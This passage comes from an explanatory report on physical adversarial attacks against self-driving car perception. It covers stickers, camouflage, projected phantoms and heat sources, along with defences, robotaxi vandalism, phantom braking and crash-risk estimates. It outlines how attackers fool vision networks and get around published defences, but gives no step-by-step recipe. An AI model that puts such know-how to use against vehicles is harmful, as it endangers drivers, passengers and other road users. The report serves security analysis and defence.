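The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the network to resist it. Training takes much longer than usual because new attacks must be computed throughout, but the network runs no slower in the car.

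Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to classify small photographs into ten categories. Accuracy on unaltered images was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under a strong attack computed for that network. These were digital attacks on photographs unrelated to driving, and newer networks do better, but people assessing any such defence still want to know its accuracy both with and without an attack.

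Lyu and colleagues retrained their bird's-eye-view models on 500 images of the camouflaged car. The table shows detection scores for three of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Ordinary paint | Camouflage | Camouflage after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base, the attack's target | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 |

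After retraining, the targeted model recovered almost completely, but the smallest model regained only about a quarter of what it had lost. The tests used the same camouflage as the retraining. An attacker who knew about the retraining could compute a new pattern, and the published scores don't measure how well the retrained models would resist it or how well they detect a car in ordinary paint.

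### Finding and removing the attack

Another approach is to locate the suspicious area and cover it or correct it before the detector runs. This can work because many patches contain unusually dense detail, and some light attacks leave unusual colours. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes laser patterns that disturb a camera and its fusion with lidar, some of which simple image filters can detect. Zimmer and colleagues, whose infrared lamp changed how cameras recorded signs, trained a network to mark the affected areas. It reached an F1 score of up to 99%. This score combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall R, the share of attacks detected:

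F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A detector with a high F1 score in tests can still give mostly false alarms on the road, where attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary signs. If one sign in 100,000 has an attack on it, the car will get about 1,000 false alarms for each correct one. The car therefore needs a safe response to an alarm, such as checking a map, instead of simply braking.

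How well patch removal works also depends on how much of the object the patch covers. A stop sign is still recognisable with a few stickers masked out, but masking a poster that covers the whole sign leaves nothing to recognise. Full-body camouflage has no clear edge between the patch and the car.

An attacker who knows how the defence works can search for a patch that also gets past it, for example a smoother one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took this approach against 13 published defences of various types and got around all of them, even though the inventors had tried to test their own defences against informed attackers. A defence tested only against the original attack may therefore be much weaker than its score suggests.

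Some weaknesses have more specific fixes. In the thermal camera study, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues changed the processing so that extreme heat no longer used up the range of shades. This cut the loss of pedestrian detection accuracy from 50% to 4%. With a heat source beside a pedestrian, one detector found the person in 96.3% of images at 20 metres and in all of them at 10 metres. To stop the delayed marks, the researchers paused recalibration wherever the correction kept rising for too long. They tested these fixes on their own heat attacks and did not report a new attack designed to get around the fixes.

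Existing defences failed against the stereo-camera attack by Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues. Their own defence compares the quality of competing matches between the left and right images. If several are almost equally good, the software can recognise a repeating pattern and suppress the unreliable depth estimates. This also works for ordinary fences, so it could improve safety even without an attack.

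### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's output. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, so it avoids the problem that Tramèr and colleagues exposed.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives such a guarantee for networks that assign one label to an image. It blanks out part of the image with a mask, runs the network, and repeats this with the mask in different positions. It uses enough positions that at least one mask will completely cover any patch of the assumed size. If all the masked images get the same label, PatchCleanser accepts it. If some disagree, it adds a second mask to find which label stays the same once the patch is covered.

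The guarantee holds for an image x with the correct label y if

f(x with masks m₁ and m₂) = y for every pair of masks

The network must recognise the object even with any two areas masked. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of ordinary images correctly. It could guarantee the right answer for 62.1% of images against one square patch covering 2% of the picture.

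The remaining 38% may still resist attack, but the method does not guarantee it. The method is also slow, because with 36 masks each image needs at least 36 runs of the network. For a camera taking 20 images a second, that is at least 720 runs a second.

Road signs fit these limits badly. A distant sign may fill much less than 2% of a camera image, so a mask large enough to cover the assumed patch can also cover the entire sign. No network can then read the sign, and the proof fails. Several separate stickers, a larger poster or a projection over the whole scene may also fall outside the assumptions. Even a valid proof covers only the label of one image, so the car may still fail to brake in time.

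### Checks over time and context

Software may need to compare a suspicious image with earlier ones to make sense of it. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, a defence that checks whether an object's label matches its movement. If a patch makes a detector label a car as a person, the box the detector draws around it will still have the size and motion of a car. PercepGuard also uses context such as the automated vehicle's own speed.

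It detected 99% of attacks by opponents who knew about the defence, but raised false alarms for 5% of ordinary objects. In physical tests with displayed and projected patches, it detected 96% on average. The 5% false alarm rate would be far too high if each alarm made the car brake. The method also needs a track to examine, so it cannot help if an attack stops the detector from reporting an object at all.

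A system that waits for several consistent images can reject a phantom that appears only briefly, but it also reacts later to real hazards. At 30 mph, a car travels 6.7 metres during an extra half-second wait before braking for a real pedestrian. Systems with sign memory do the opposite and accept a sign after a short sighting.

The Ben-Gurion team developed a defence specifically for phantoms, which it called GhostBusters. After a detector reports an object, four small neural networks examine different kinds of evidence:

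- the context, such as whether the surroundings are a normal place for a sign
- the surface, where a projection may show the texture of a tree or wall
- the light, since a projected sign may be unusually bright
- the depth, which the network judges from movement between images

In GhostBusters, a fifth network combines the results of the other four. In tests, Nassi and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejected no real objects, and it still detected 99.4% of phantoms. It needs only a camera, so a carmaker could in principle add it to existing vehicles through a software update. To fool it, an attacker would have to make the image convincing in several respects at once. The researchers also tested its resistance to adversarial examples.

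The 99.4% figure applies to the phantoms and conditions in those tests. A printed picture in daylight would not have the unusual brightness of a projection, and a real stop sign painted on a board in the wrong place would pass the surface check. Zero false alarms in a test set does not mean there would be none among the millions of objects that a fleet passes.

### What manufacturers have disclosed

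Manufacturers disclose more about their sensors than about how their software resolves conflicting readings. Waymo has said that it combines cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla has built its driving system around cameras. Cao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that production systems mostly used some form of sensor fusion, but fusion designs differ greatly in how they respond when one sensor is wrong.

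Companies have been less open about defences against deliberate attacks. According to heise online's *Study*, the University of Florida team told some makers of thermal cameras about its findings, and companies generally do not disclose their algorithms. Mobileye has described maps as a check on its cameras. However, no carmaker or robotaxi company appears to have announced that its vehicles use GhostBusters, PercepGuard or a certified patch defence, or to have published their error rates under physical attack. Some may use similar methods without disclosing it, so outside researchers have to test finished cars and guess at the reasons for the results.

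## What has happened on public roads

Keyword searches of news coverage, the web and research papers up to early December 2026 found no crash that anyone had traced to a deliberate attack on a vehicle's perception. The searches would probably have found a case that reached a court or the national news. They did not cover the individual crash reports that companies file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, so they could have missed an attack recorded only in those reports.

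Two public collections of AI failures contain the nearest cases. One is Keen Security Lab's 2019 test, in which stickers led a Tesla into the oncoming lane. This test is listed in the AI Incident Database as *Tesla Autopilot’s Lane Recognition Allegedly Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*. The AI Incident Database (2022) reclassified it from an incident to an "issue" after updating its definition of an incident.

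In the other case, a content creator named Jason Carr got Waymo's driverless cars to stop by wearing a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign, according to the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024). The OECD classed this as a hazard because it could have led to harm but did not.

Carr's shirt was an appearing attack that worked on a commercial company's vehicles without a computed pattern. Lidar and radar could have detected a person standing there, but not whether the sign on his chest applied to the cars. Stopping may be sensible anyway, since school crossing guards and road workers also hold up stop signs.

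### How an attack could go unrecorded

An attacker can quickly peel tape off a sign after a crash, so police may find an ordinary sign. Tape can therefore leave as little evidence as a projected image.

The car's own recordings might still show the alteration, but outsiders cannot always get them. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes an attack in San Francisco in May 2026, when two vandals shattered the windscreen of a Waymo car with a rider in the front seat. The rider was trapped for about ten minutes and thought his life was in danger. Waymo later refused to give him the video, saying he had no proper legal justification for the request. The police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges. A passenger whose car swerved for no apparent reason would have even less basis for a request, because they would not know whether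 an attack had taken place.

A video also doesn't show how the software interpreted the scene. To learn that, investigators need the manufacturer's logs or someone who can run the network on the recorded images. When the car was using driver assistance, they have little reason to do this, because the driver was responsible for the car and inattention is a sufficient explanation. Feldman and colleagues lacked the same data when they investigated Teslas' crashes with parked emergency vehicles.

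These gaps could hide a few attacks, but probably not many. A sticker that worked would mislead every vulnerable car until someone removed it, and repeated errors at one junction would attract attention, particularly from a taxi company that can compare recordings from across its fleet. An attack that used light against a single car would be much easier to miss.

### Cones, fire and eggs

Simpler hostile acts are well documented. In the summer of 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel protested against robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A car with a cone on it stayed still until someone removed the cone. The protesters exploited the software's caution and did not have to mislead the car's perception, because the cone was really there.

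Other people have used the same caution to trap riders. In September 2024, according to NBC Bay Area, two men in San Francisco stopped a robotaxi by standing in front of it while a woman was inside. In another incident, a group spray-painted a car while the three women in it screamed. One of the women called Waymo's support line because the car would not move.

Violence against the cars goes back further. InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California* reports that in July 2022 a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, ran out in front of a Waymo car, jumped on its bonnet and damaged the windscreen. The car still had a safety driver, who braked in time. Fortune (2025) reports that a man with a hatchet later chased several taxis belonging to Waymo's former rival Cruise around San Francisco, sometimes with passengers inside.

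The Santa Monica Daily Press lists three of the best-known cases since then. In February 2024, people set a Waymo car on fire during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown. That summer, a man faced 17 counts of felony vandalism for slashing the tyres of 17 Waymo cars over three nights. In January 2025, a crowd in Los Angeles tore a door off an empty car, smashed its windows and flattened at least one tyre.

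In June 2025, people burned and spray-painted Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Analysts quoted by Fortune estimated that each car cost $150,000 to $200,000. Time reported several possible motives, including causing obstruction. The Santa Monica Daily Press noted that some people see the cars as symbols of intrusive technology and as mobile surveillance devices.

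The attacks continued in 2026. There was one in May, and *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that Los Angeles police arrested a man in July after a bystander filmed another, on a Waymo car in daylight.

A man in Denver may be the most persistent attacker. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police link him to at least 30 eggings since Waymo began offering rides there in September 2026. He has also blocked the cars with his Toyota and with traffic cones. The district attorney's office said it did not believe he had committed a crime, because there was no damage, but officials were still investigating. Waymo disagrees that there was no damage, and has had to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 to clean them.

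Egg on a camera lens interferes with perception, but software can detect a blocked camera more easily than it can detect that a clear image shows something false. Waymo complained about cleaning and lost service, not about a driving error.

These reports describe wrecked cars and frightened riders, but no injured riders. Nearly all the attackers wanted to stop, damage or deface a car, and for that it was enough to make the car stop. None appears to have tried to make a car hit somebody.

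### Braking for nothing

Cars also misread the road without being attacked, and these errors show what a successful attack might do in traffic. False braking has the longest record. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating "phantom braking" in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars using cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2022), the document that opened the investigation, listed 354 complaints and no crashes.

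NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars and the agency had received 1,182 complaints, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Tesla's records brought the total to about 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates. The agency identified no collisions.

Drivers typically said the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead to explain it. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and the cars did not stop completely or steer out of their lane. Some of Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

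Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but stated that closing it did not rule out a defect.

If each of the 25,900 reports describes a separate event, the true crash rate is unlikely to be above about 1 in 8,600, because none of the reports involved a crash. This is fairly reassuring about appearing attacks, since a false object ahead of the car could cause the same kind of braking.

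How far the reassurance extends depends on how much speed the car loses. Suppose the driver behind was travelling at the same speed and copies the braking after a delay τ. The gap between the two cars then shrinks by

lost gap = τ × Δv

where Δv is the total drop in speed. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a drop of 15 mph costs 10 metres. A complete stop from 65 mph costs 44 metres, and a driver following one second behind has only 29. An attack that brings a car to a halt on a fast road would therefore be much more dangerous than the typical event in NHTSA's files.

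The Tesla investigation also did not cover automatic emergency braking, a separate system. NHTSA's investigation of false emergency braking in Hondas, which it expanded in 2024, did include reports of crashes and injuries.

### False signs and missed hazards

In an accidental misreading in 2020, a Tesla stopped for a Burger King sign that it had mistaken for a stop sign. No harm followed, and the restaurant chain used the event in its advertising, according to OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020). The same year, a Model 3 mistook flags with the word "COOP" written vertically for traffic lights, according to the AI Incident Database's *Le pilote automatique Tesla confond les lettres rouges du drapeau*. The same database's *Tesla FSD Misidentified Truck Hauling Traffic Lights as Trail of Traffic Lights* describes another Tesla that followed a truck carrying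 traffic lights and detected a trail of them along the road. In 2021, a driver filmed a Tesla repeatedly mistaking the moon for a yellow light.

An attacker could have caused any of these errors with very little effort, because the objects only needed some resemblance to a sign or a light, not a computed pattern. But a false stop sign or traffic light usually makes a car slow down, and the driver can see that it isn't real.

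Failing to detect a real hazard has been far more serious. The AI Incident Database's *Tesla* records a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a white articulated lorry and the Tesla's driver died. OECD's *Tesla FSD Fails to Detect Trains at Railroad Crossings* (2025) describes at least one collision with a train and several near misses. In October 2024, crash reports led NHTSA to open an investigation, covering about 2.4 million Teslas, into Full Self-Driving collisions in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the alleged defect as a failure to detect that the system's view had deteriorated and to warn the driver properly. The preliminary stage of the investigation ended in March 2026.

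On cars that remember signs, appearing attacks are easier than hiding attacks. Accidental false detections have mostly led to complaints, but a missed obstacle can kill. An attacker who wanted to cause deaths would therefore have to attempt a hiding attack, or use an appearing attack and rely on the driver behind reacting too late.

Driverless taxis make mistakes about hazards too. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 of them in June 2026 because cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Barmann mentions an earlier fault that sent Waymo cars into deeply flooded streets in San Antonio. On 4 July 2026, at least two Waymo cars drove through lit fireworks in San Francisco, and one, which was empty, caught fire (Maxwell, 2026, *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty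 Robotaxi Catches Fire*).

These failures may have come from perception or from planning, since a car can detect a barrier and still choose a bad path. No driver was present to correct them. Because the cars share software, a few incidents at construction sites led to a recall of thousands of vehicles.

### A missing stop sign in Florida

Human drivers depend on signs too. Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, three 18-year-old men drove into a junction in Hillsborough County, Florida, without stopping. The stop sign was lying face down in the grass. A truck with the right of way hit their car from the side, and all three died.

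Police charged two men and a woman, aged 19 and 20, who had stolen road signs in the area. The Spokesman-Review reported that they admitted taking 19 signs "for a rush" but denied touching the stop sign. In May 1997, a jury convicted them of manslaughter and theft. The Los Angeles Times (1997) described this as apparently the first American case in which vandalizing a traffic sign had led to a multiple manslaughter conviction. The judge sentenced each of them to 15 years in prison, though he said he did not believe they had meant to kill anyone.

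The manslaughter convictions were later overturned. The US National Registry of Exonerations describes how the evidence weakened. At the trial, a friend of the defendants had said he believed they took the signs the night before the crash. He later testified that he had lied because the prosecutor threatened him, but the prosecutor denied threatening him. A man who drove past the day before the crash had seen a truck reversing towards the sign, and found the sign on the ground when he came back from lunch. Other witnesses said it had already been down for days.

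In *Cole v. State* (2001), decided on 28 February, the Florida District Court of Appeal ordered a new trial for one of the defendants. It called the case "extremely close" and ruled that the prosecutor's remarks in her closing argument were a fundamental error. It reached the same decision for a second defendant in *Baillie v. State* (2001), and the third also won an appeal. Prosecutors dropped all the manslaughter charges that May.

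The case is therefore good evidence that a missing stop sign can cause a fatal crash, but not that someone deliberately removed this one. The courts never settled how the sign came down, even though three people had died, there was a full trial, and the sign was lying at the scene. A crash caused by a sticker on a sign or by a lamp would be even harder for investigators to explain if someone had since peeled off the sticker or switched off the lamp.

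If the witnesses who saw the sign down days earlier were right, other drivers had since crossed the junction without a fatal crash. Some probably knew the road, some may have slowed down anyway, and others may have met no traffic. On the night of the crash, a truck was in the way, which is the fifth link between an altered sign and a crash.

A driverless car with a stored map might have stopped at that junction, because its map would still have included the sign. Removing a sign is most effective against drivers who don't know the road and cars that rely on their cameras.

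### Why attackers have had little reason to try

Someone who wants to cause a crash already has cruder ways to do it. In October 2017, teenagers in Michigan threw a rock from a bridge over an interstate highway and killed a man in a van below. A rock can break the windscreen of any car, whether a person or a computer is driving. The attacker does not need to understand neural networks, match a printer's colours or rely on a pattern made for one model working on another.

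A criminal could also have little certainty that a published attack would work. RAND, an American research organisation, wrote that many proposed adversarial attacks have "questionable real-world relevance". *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, an April 2026 review, found only 15 papers that included real-world testing, and even fewer that tested in varied conditions.

But a lack of technical knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. McAfee's final attack needed only a strip of tape, and Carr's needed only a T-shirt. For the more complicated attacks, only the first person has to do the computing, and anyone could then print a pattern known to work on a popular car.

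A lack of profit probably matters more. People carry out adversarial attacks when there is money in them. MITRE, an American non-profit that collects case studies of attacks on AI, cites an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system that caused losses of over $77 million. Making a stranger's car run a stop sign earns the attacker nothing. A criminal might profit from diverting a cargo, as Sun and colleagues imagined, or from blackmailing a taxi company, but the searches found no example of anyone using a perception attack to do either.

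Some people endanger others with nothing to gain. In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration received more than 12,000 reports of lasers pointed at aircraft. A laser pointer is cheap and needs no preparation. If misleading a car became that easy, the lack of profit would do much less to prevent attacks.

People who are angry at robotaxi companies have a motive to attack the cars, but a perception attack is a poor form of protest because bystanders may not realise that it has happened, whereas they can see a burning car or a cone on a bonnet. A hidden attack would suit someone who wanted a crash to look like a fault in the vehicle, for example to discredit a company or conceal an attempt on a passenger's life. Crash investigators would also be most likely to miss this kind of attack.

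## How much crash risk the attacks add

Nobody has measured how many crashes physical attacks cause per mile driven. Researchers could estimate this rate by measuring or assuming a number for each of the five links between an altered sign and a crash.

### The formula and its missing data

The model's error and the vehicle's response together give the chance of a wrong manoeuvre. That leaves four terms:

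added crashes per million miles = E × M × U × C

E is the number of active attacks a car meets per million miles. M is the chance that an encounter leads to a wrong manoeuvre, U is the chance that no person or system corrects it in time, and C is the chance that another road user or an obstacle is in the way. Multiplying M, U and C gives the chance that one encounter causes a crash.

There are no data for E. No known crash has a confirmed link to an attack, but nobody counts the altered signs that cars pass safely. The data for M come from simulators and a few production cars. There is more evidence for U than for the other terms, but it comes from drivers facing ordinary hazards. No demonstration has measured C, because researchers keep other traffic away from their tests.

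The 6.67% that Wang and colleagues found on production cars is the share of test combinations that worked, not the chance that a passing car misreads a sign, so it does not measure M. Results on research models also predicted poorly which combinations would work. One of the two that worked used an attack whose inventors had reported a success rate below 20% on unfamiliar detectors.

### Current crash rates

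American police recorded 6.18 million crashes in 2024 over 3.29 trillion miles of driving, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). That is 1.9 crashes per million miles. Many crashes involve two or more vehicles, so the average vehicle is in about 3.3 crashes per million miles. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, estimates that 13.1 million crashes happened that year, including unreported ones, or 4 per million miles.

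Deaths are much rarer, at 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024. NHTSA estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*) and projects 0.99 for early 2026 (*Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats*, 2026).

The best figures for driverless cars come from Waymo, whose taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company compares its taxis with human drivers in the same areas, on the same kinds of street. The table shows vehicles in crashes per million miles.

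| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The human injury rate includes an allowance for unreported crashes. Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately because it has driven too few miles. At the 2025 national rate for human drivers, only about three people would have died over that distance.

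An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, supports the general result. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than for human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

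Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers all the driverless operators by comparing their types of crash instead of their crash rates.

Waymo's crash record also limits how much harm attacks can have done to its fleet so far. A car that ran a hidden stop sign would be most likely to hit crossing traffic. Waymo counted 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. Even if attacks had caused all 15, they would have added only 0.06 injury crashes per million miles. False braking is harder to rule out, because it would tend to cause rear-end crashes. Waymo counted 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 169, which is the smallest reduction for any type of injury crash it lists.

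A few attacks would not be visible in the crash totals. A rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles is about 182 crashes, and chance alone would typically shift that count by about 13 (√182). A 1% rise would add fewer than two crashes, so investigators would have to find any crashes caused by attacks case by case.

### What Tesla's figures can support

Tesla owners drove nearly 2 billion miles with Full Self-Driving in 2025, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety studies supporting its application for approval in Europe. Cars using the system had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may switch the system on where driving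 is easier, so the studies cannot show that the system caused the reduction.

Tesla's comparison with the average American driver is weaker. Reuters (2026) found that the company compared its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. This inflated Tesla's advantage from about threefold to tenfold. Tesla says the federal data are the closest match to its own definition of a major collision, but accepts that the method has limits.

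Even the threefold advantage comes from comparing Teslas averaging 4.1 years old with American vehicles averaging 12.8, many of which lack automatic braking. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, preferred to compare Full Self-Driving with Teslas that people drive themselves. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, he calculated that this comparison gave an advantage of 1.8 times, but he thought the data too flawed to establish even that.

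These figures describe the car and its driver together, which is a bigger problem for estimating the risk from attacks. A low crash rate could mean that the software rarely makes mistakes or that drivers usually correct them, so it gives neither M nor U. It also cannot show how the same software would perform without a driver.

There is far less data on Tesla's taxis. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or about 17.5 per million miles. This rate is not comparable with the national rate of 3.3, because taxi companies also report minor bumps. IIHS judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of the automated-vehicle crashes it examined. If the same share applied in Austin, people would probably have reported about three of the 14 crashes, which is too few to estimate a rate.

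### How well supervising drivers take over

The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviewed 59 studies of Level 2 driver assistance. Drivers using it generally paid less attention and were less ready to respond than when they drove manually. But the review also covers work by Shutko and colleagues, who found that Tesla owners kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time while using Autopilot.

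But drivers can watch the road and still fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes test-track experiments with 106 drivers, 76 of whom faced a hazard after supervising a highly reliable system for 30 minutes. The car ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Reminders had kept these drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but the drivers apparently expected the car to avoid the obstacle. Only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed.

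A hidden stop sign would create a similar problem, because the driver has to notice that the car has not begun to brake. Suppose the car normally brakes gently for a stop sign, starting 26 metres away at 30 mph. If it doesn't, the driver has about 0.85 seconds to start braking hard and still stop at the line. A driver who starts braking hard 1.2 seconds after the car should have begun to brake will stop about 5 metres past the line. One who takes 2.5 seconds will stop about 22 metres past it, probably on the far side of the junction.

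A driver who brakes whenever they would have without the system avoids this delay, but may lose the habit. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that a supervising driver will have stopped paying attention to stop signs long before the system misses one, and that reacting instantly to rare errors would take superhuman ability.

Sudden acceleration or braking is easier to notice, so U is likely to be higher for attacks that hide stop signs than for tape on a speed limit sign.

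Carmakers try to reduce U by monitoring the driver. Tesla uses a cabin camera and steering sensors, gives increasingly urgent warnings, and stops the car if the driver does not respond. In North America, only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds after an attention warning. This suggests that most drivers were looking where they should, but drivers can still crash while doing so, as did the 21 who crashed on the test track.

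### What replaces the driver

A driverless car relies on maps, other sensors and fixed rules to correct an error. Waymo maps a city in detail before starting service there. Former employees told Reuters that Tesla also recorded traffic lights and signs in its Austin service area before the launch, although its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said the technology did not need detailed local maps.

Waymo's cars can also request help from remote staff, who Waymo says give a car extra information in difficult or unusual situations. This should help when the system detects that it is uncertain, but an attack can make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence, and nothing would then prompt the car to request help.

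U for a driverless car therefore depends on the target. It could be close to zero for a permanent stop sign that is on the map, and much higher for a temporary sign at roadworks. No company has published a measurement for either case.

### How many attacks would raise the crash rate by 1%

Suppose cars normally have 2 crashes per million miles, close to the national rate. A 1% rise is then 0.02, and the number of encounters it takes is

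E = 0.02 / (M × U × C)

The table does this calculation for two sets of assumptions, neither of which was measured on the road. In the low case, the attacker puts up a sign without knowing which cars it will fool, so the table uses the 6.67% from the production-car tests for M. In the high case, the attacker has already found a sign that works on the targeted model and puts it in a busy place.

| | Low case | High case |
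|---|---|---|
| Wrong manoeuvre (M) | 0.067 | 1 |
| Not corrected (U) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Someone or something in the way (C) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a crash per encounter | 0.00067 | 0.15 |
| Encounters per million miles for a 1% rise | about 30 | about 0.13 |

In the low case, a car would have to encounter an attack about every 33,000 miles, or roughly once every three years for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year. In the high case, one encounter every 7.5 million miles is enough, so only about one such driver in 600 would encounter an attack in a given year.

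The chance of a crash per encounter is about 220 times higher in the high case than in the low case. A factor of 15 comes from M, 5 from U and 3 from C, so the attacker's knowledge of the car matters most. The low case also assumes that fewer drivers crash than the 28% who did on the test track. If U were 0.28, about 11 encounters per million miles would be enough instead of 30.

The number of encounters needed to raise the crash rate by a given percentage also depends on the baseline. At the average vehicle's rate of 3.3 crashes per million miles, a 1% rise takes about 50 encounters in the low case and 0.22 in the high case. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it takes 10 and 0.04, assuming that every crash caused by an attack injures someone. Fewer attacks produce the same percentage rise in a safer fleet, but that rise also represents fewer crashes.

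Teslas drove 2 billion miles with Full Self-Driving in 2025. For a fleet that drives that far in a year, a 1% rise on the baseline of 2 crashes per million miles would mean 40 more crashes. Causing that many would take about 60,000 encounters with an attack in the low case and 270 in the high case.

### What an average hides

Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 cars of one model pass an altered sign. If each had an independent 6.7% chance of misreading it, about 67 would do so. But the production-car tests suggest that either every car of that model would misread the sign or none would. In that case, the average is still 67 errors, with a 6.7% chance of 1,000 and a 93.3% chance of none.

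An average also doesn't account for the attacker's choice of place. If half of all junctions are empty and the other half have a 20% chance of crossing traffic, the average for C is 10%, but C is 20% for an attacker who picks a busy junction. The time of day can raise U. In a Swedish study covered by the Department for Transport, driver assistance made people sleepier mainly at night. Multiplying the averages for M, U and C therefore underestimates the risk from an attacker who chooses conditions in which all three are high.

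One sign can reach many cars. If 10,000 vehicles pass a junction each day and 2% are a vulnerable model with the system switched on, a sign there would produce 200 encounters a day. At that rate, it could account for the high case's 270 encounters in less than a day and a half.

In practice, someone would probably intervene sooner. With a 15% chance of a crash per encounter, the first crash would happen after about seven encounters on average, or within an hour at that junction. Police might not suspect the sign at first, but several similar crashes in a day would lead them to investigate. If the chance were 0.067%, the sign could stay up much longer, because it would cause about one crash a week.

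Copying is a more serious problem, since removing one sign does nothing about the others. The expected number of crashes is

copies × vulnerable cars per day × days in place × chance of a crash per encounter

A hundred copies at junctions like this one, each in place for three days, would produce 60,000 encounters. Even in the low case, that would mean about 40 crashes, equal to a 1% rise in a year's crashes for the 2-billion-mile fleet.

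Differences between car models limit how much crash risk an attack adds. Only one of the four production cars that Wang and colleagues tested missed an altered sign, so someone who copied that attack would have to wait for that model to pass. A software update can also change the network enough to make a pattern useless, and a company can send the update to all its cars at once.

A software update only helps if the company knows about the attack and its fix works. Tesla and Mobileye announced no plan to fix the older cars that misread McAfee's taped sign. After a 2023 recall, Tesla updated Autopilot to keep drivers more attentive, but Reuters reported in May 2026 that NHTSA was still investigating whether the changes were enough. A former Tesla worker said a measure of Full Self-Driving's safety went up and down "like the stock market" from one update to the next, so an update could introduce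 a new weakness while removing an old one.

### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

Tech Brew (2026) reports evidence that people hold self-driving vehicles to a higher standard than human drivers. That evidence does not show whether the vehicles' vulnerability to attack justifies the higher standard.

People who think only total harm counts would say that a death caused by a sticker is no worse than one caused by a drunk driver. NHTSA attributes 11,904 deaths in 2024 to crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers. If driverless cars hurt fewer people overall, delaying them leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled this choice and found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its own results strengthen the argument, since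 its cars are already much safer than human drivers.

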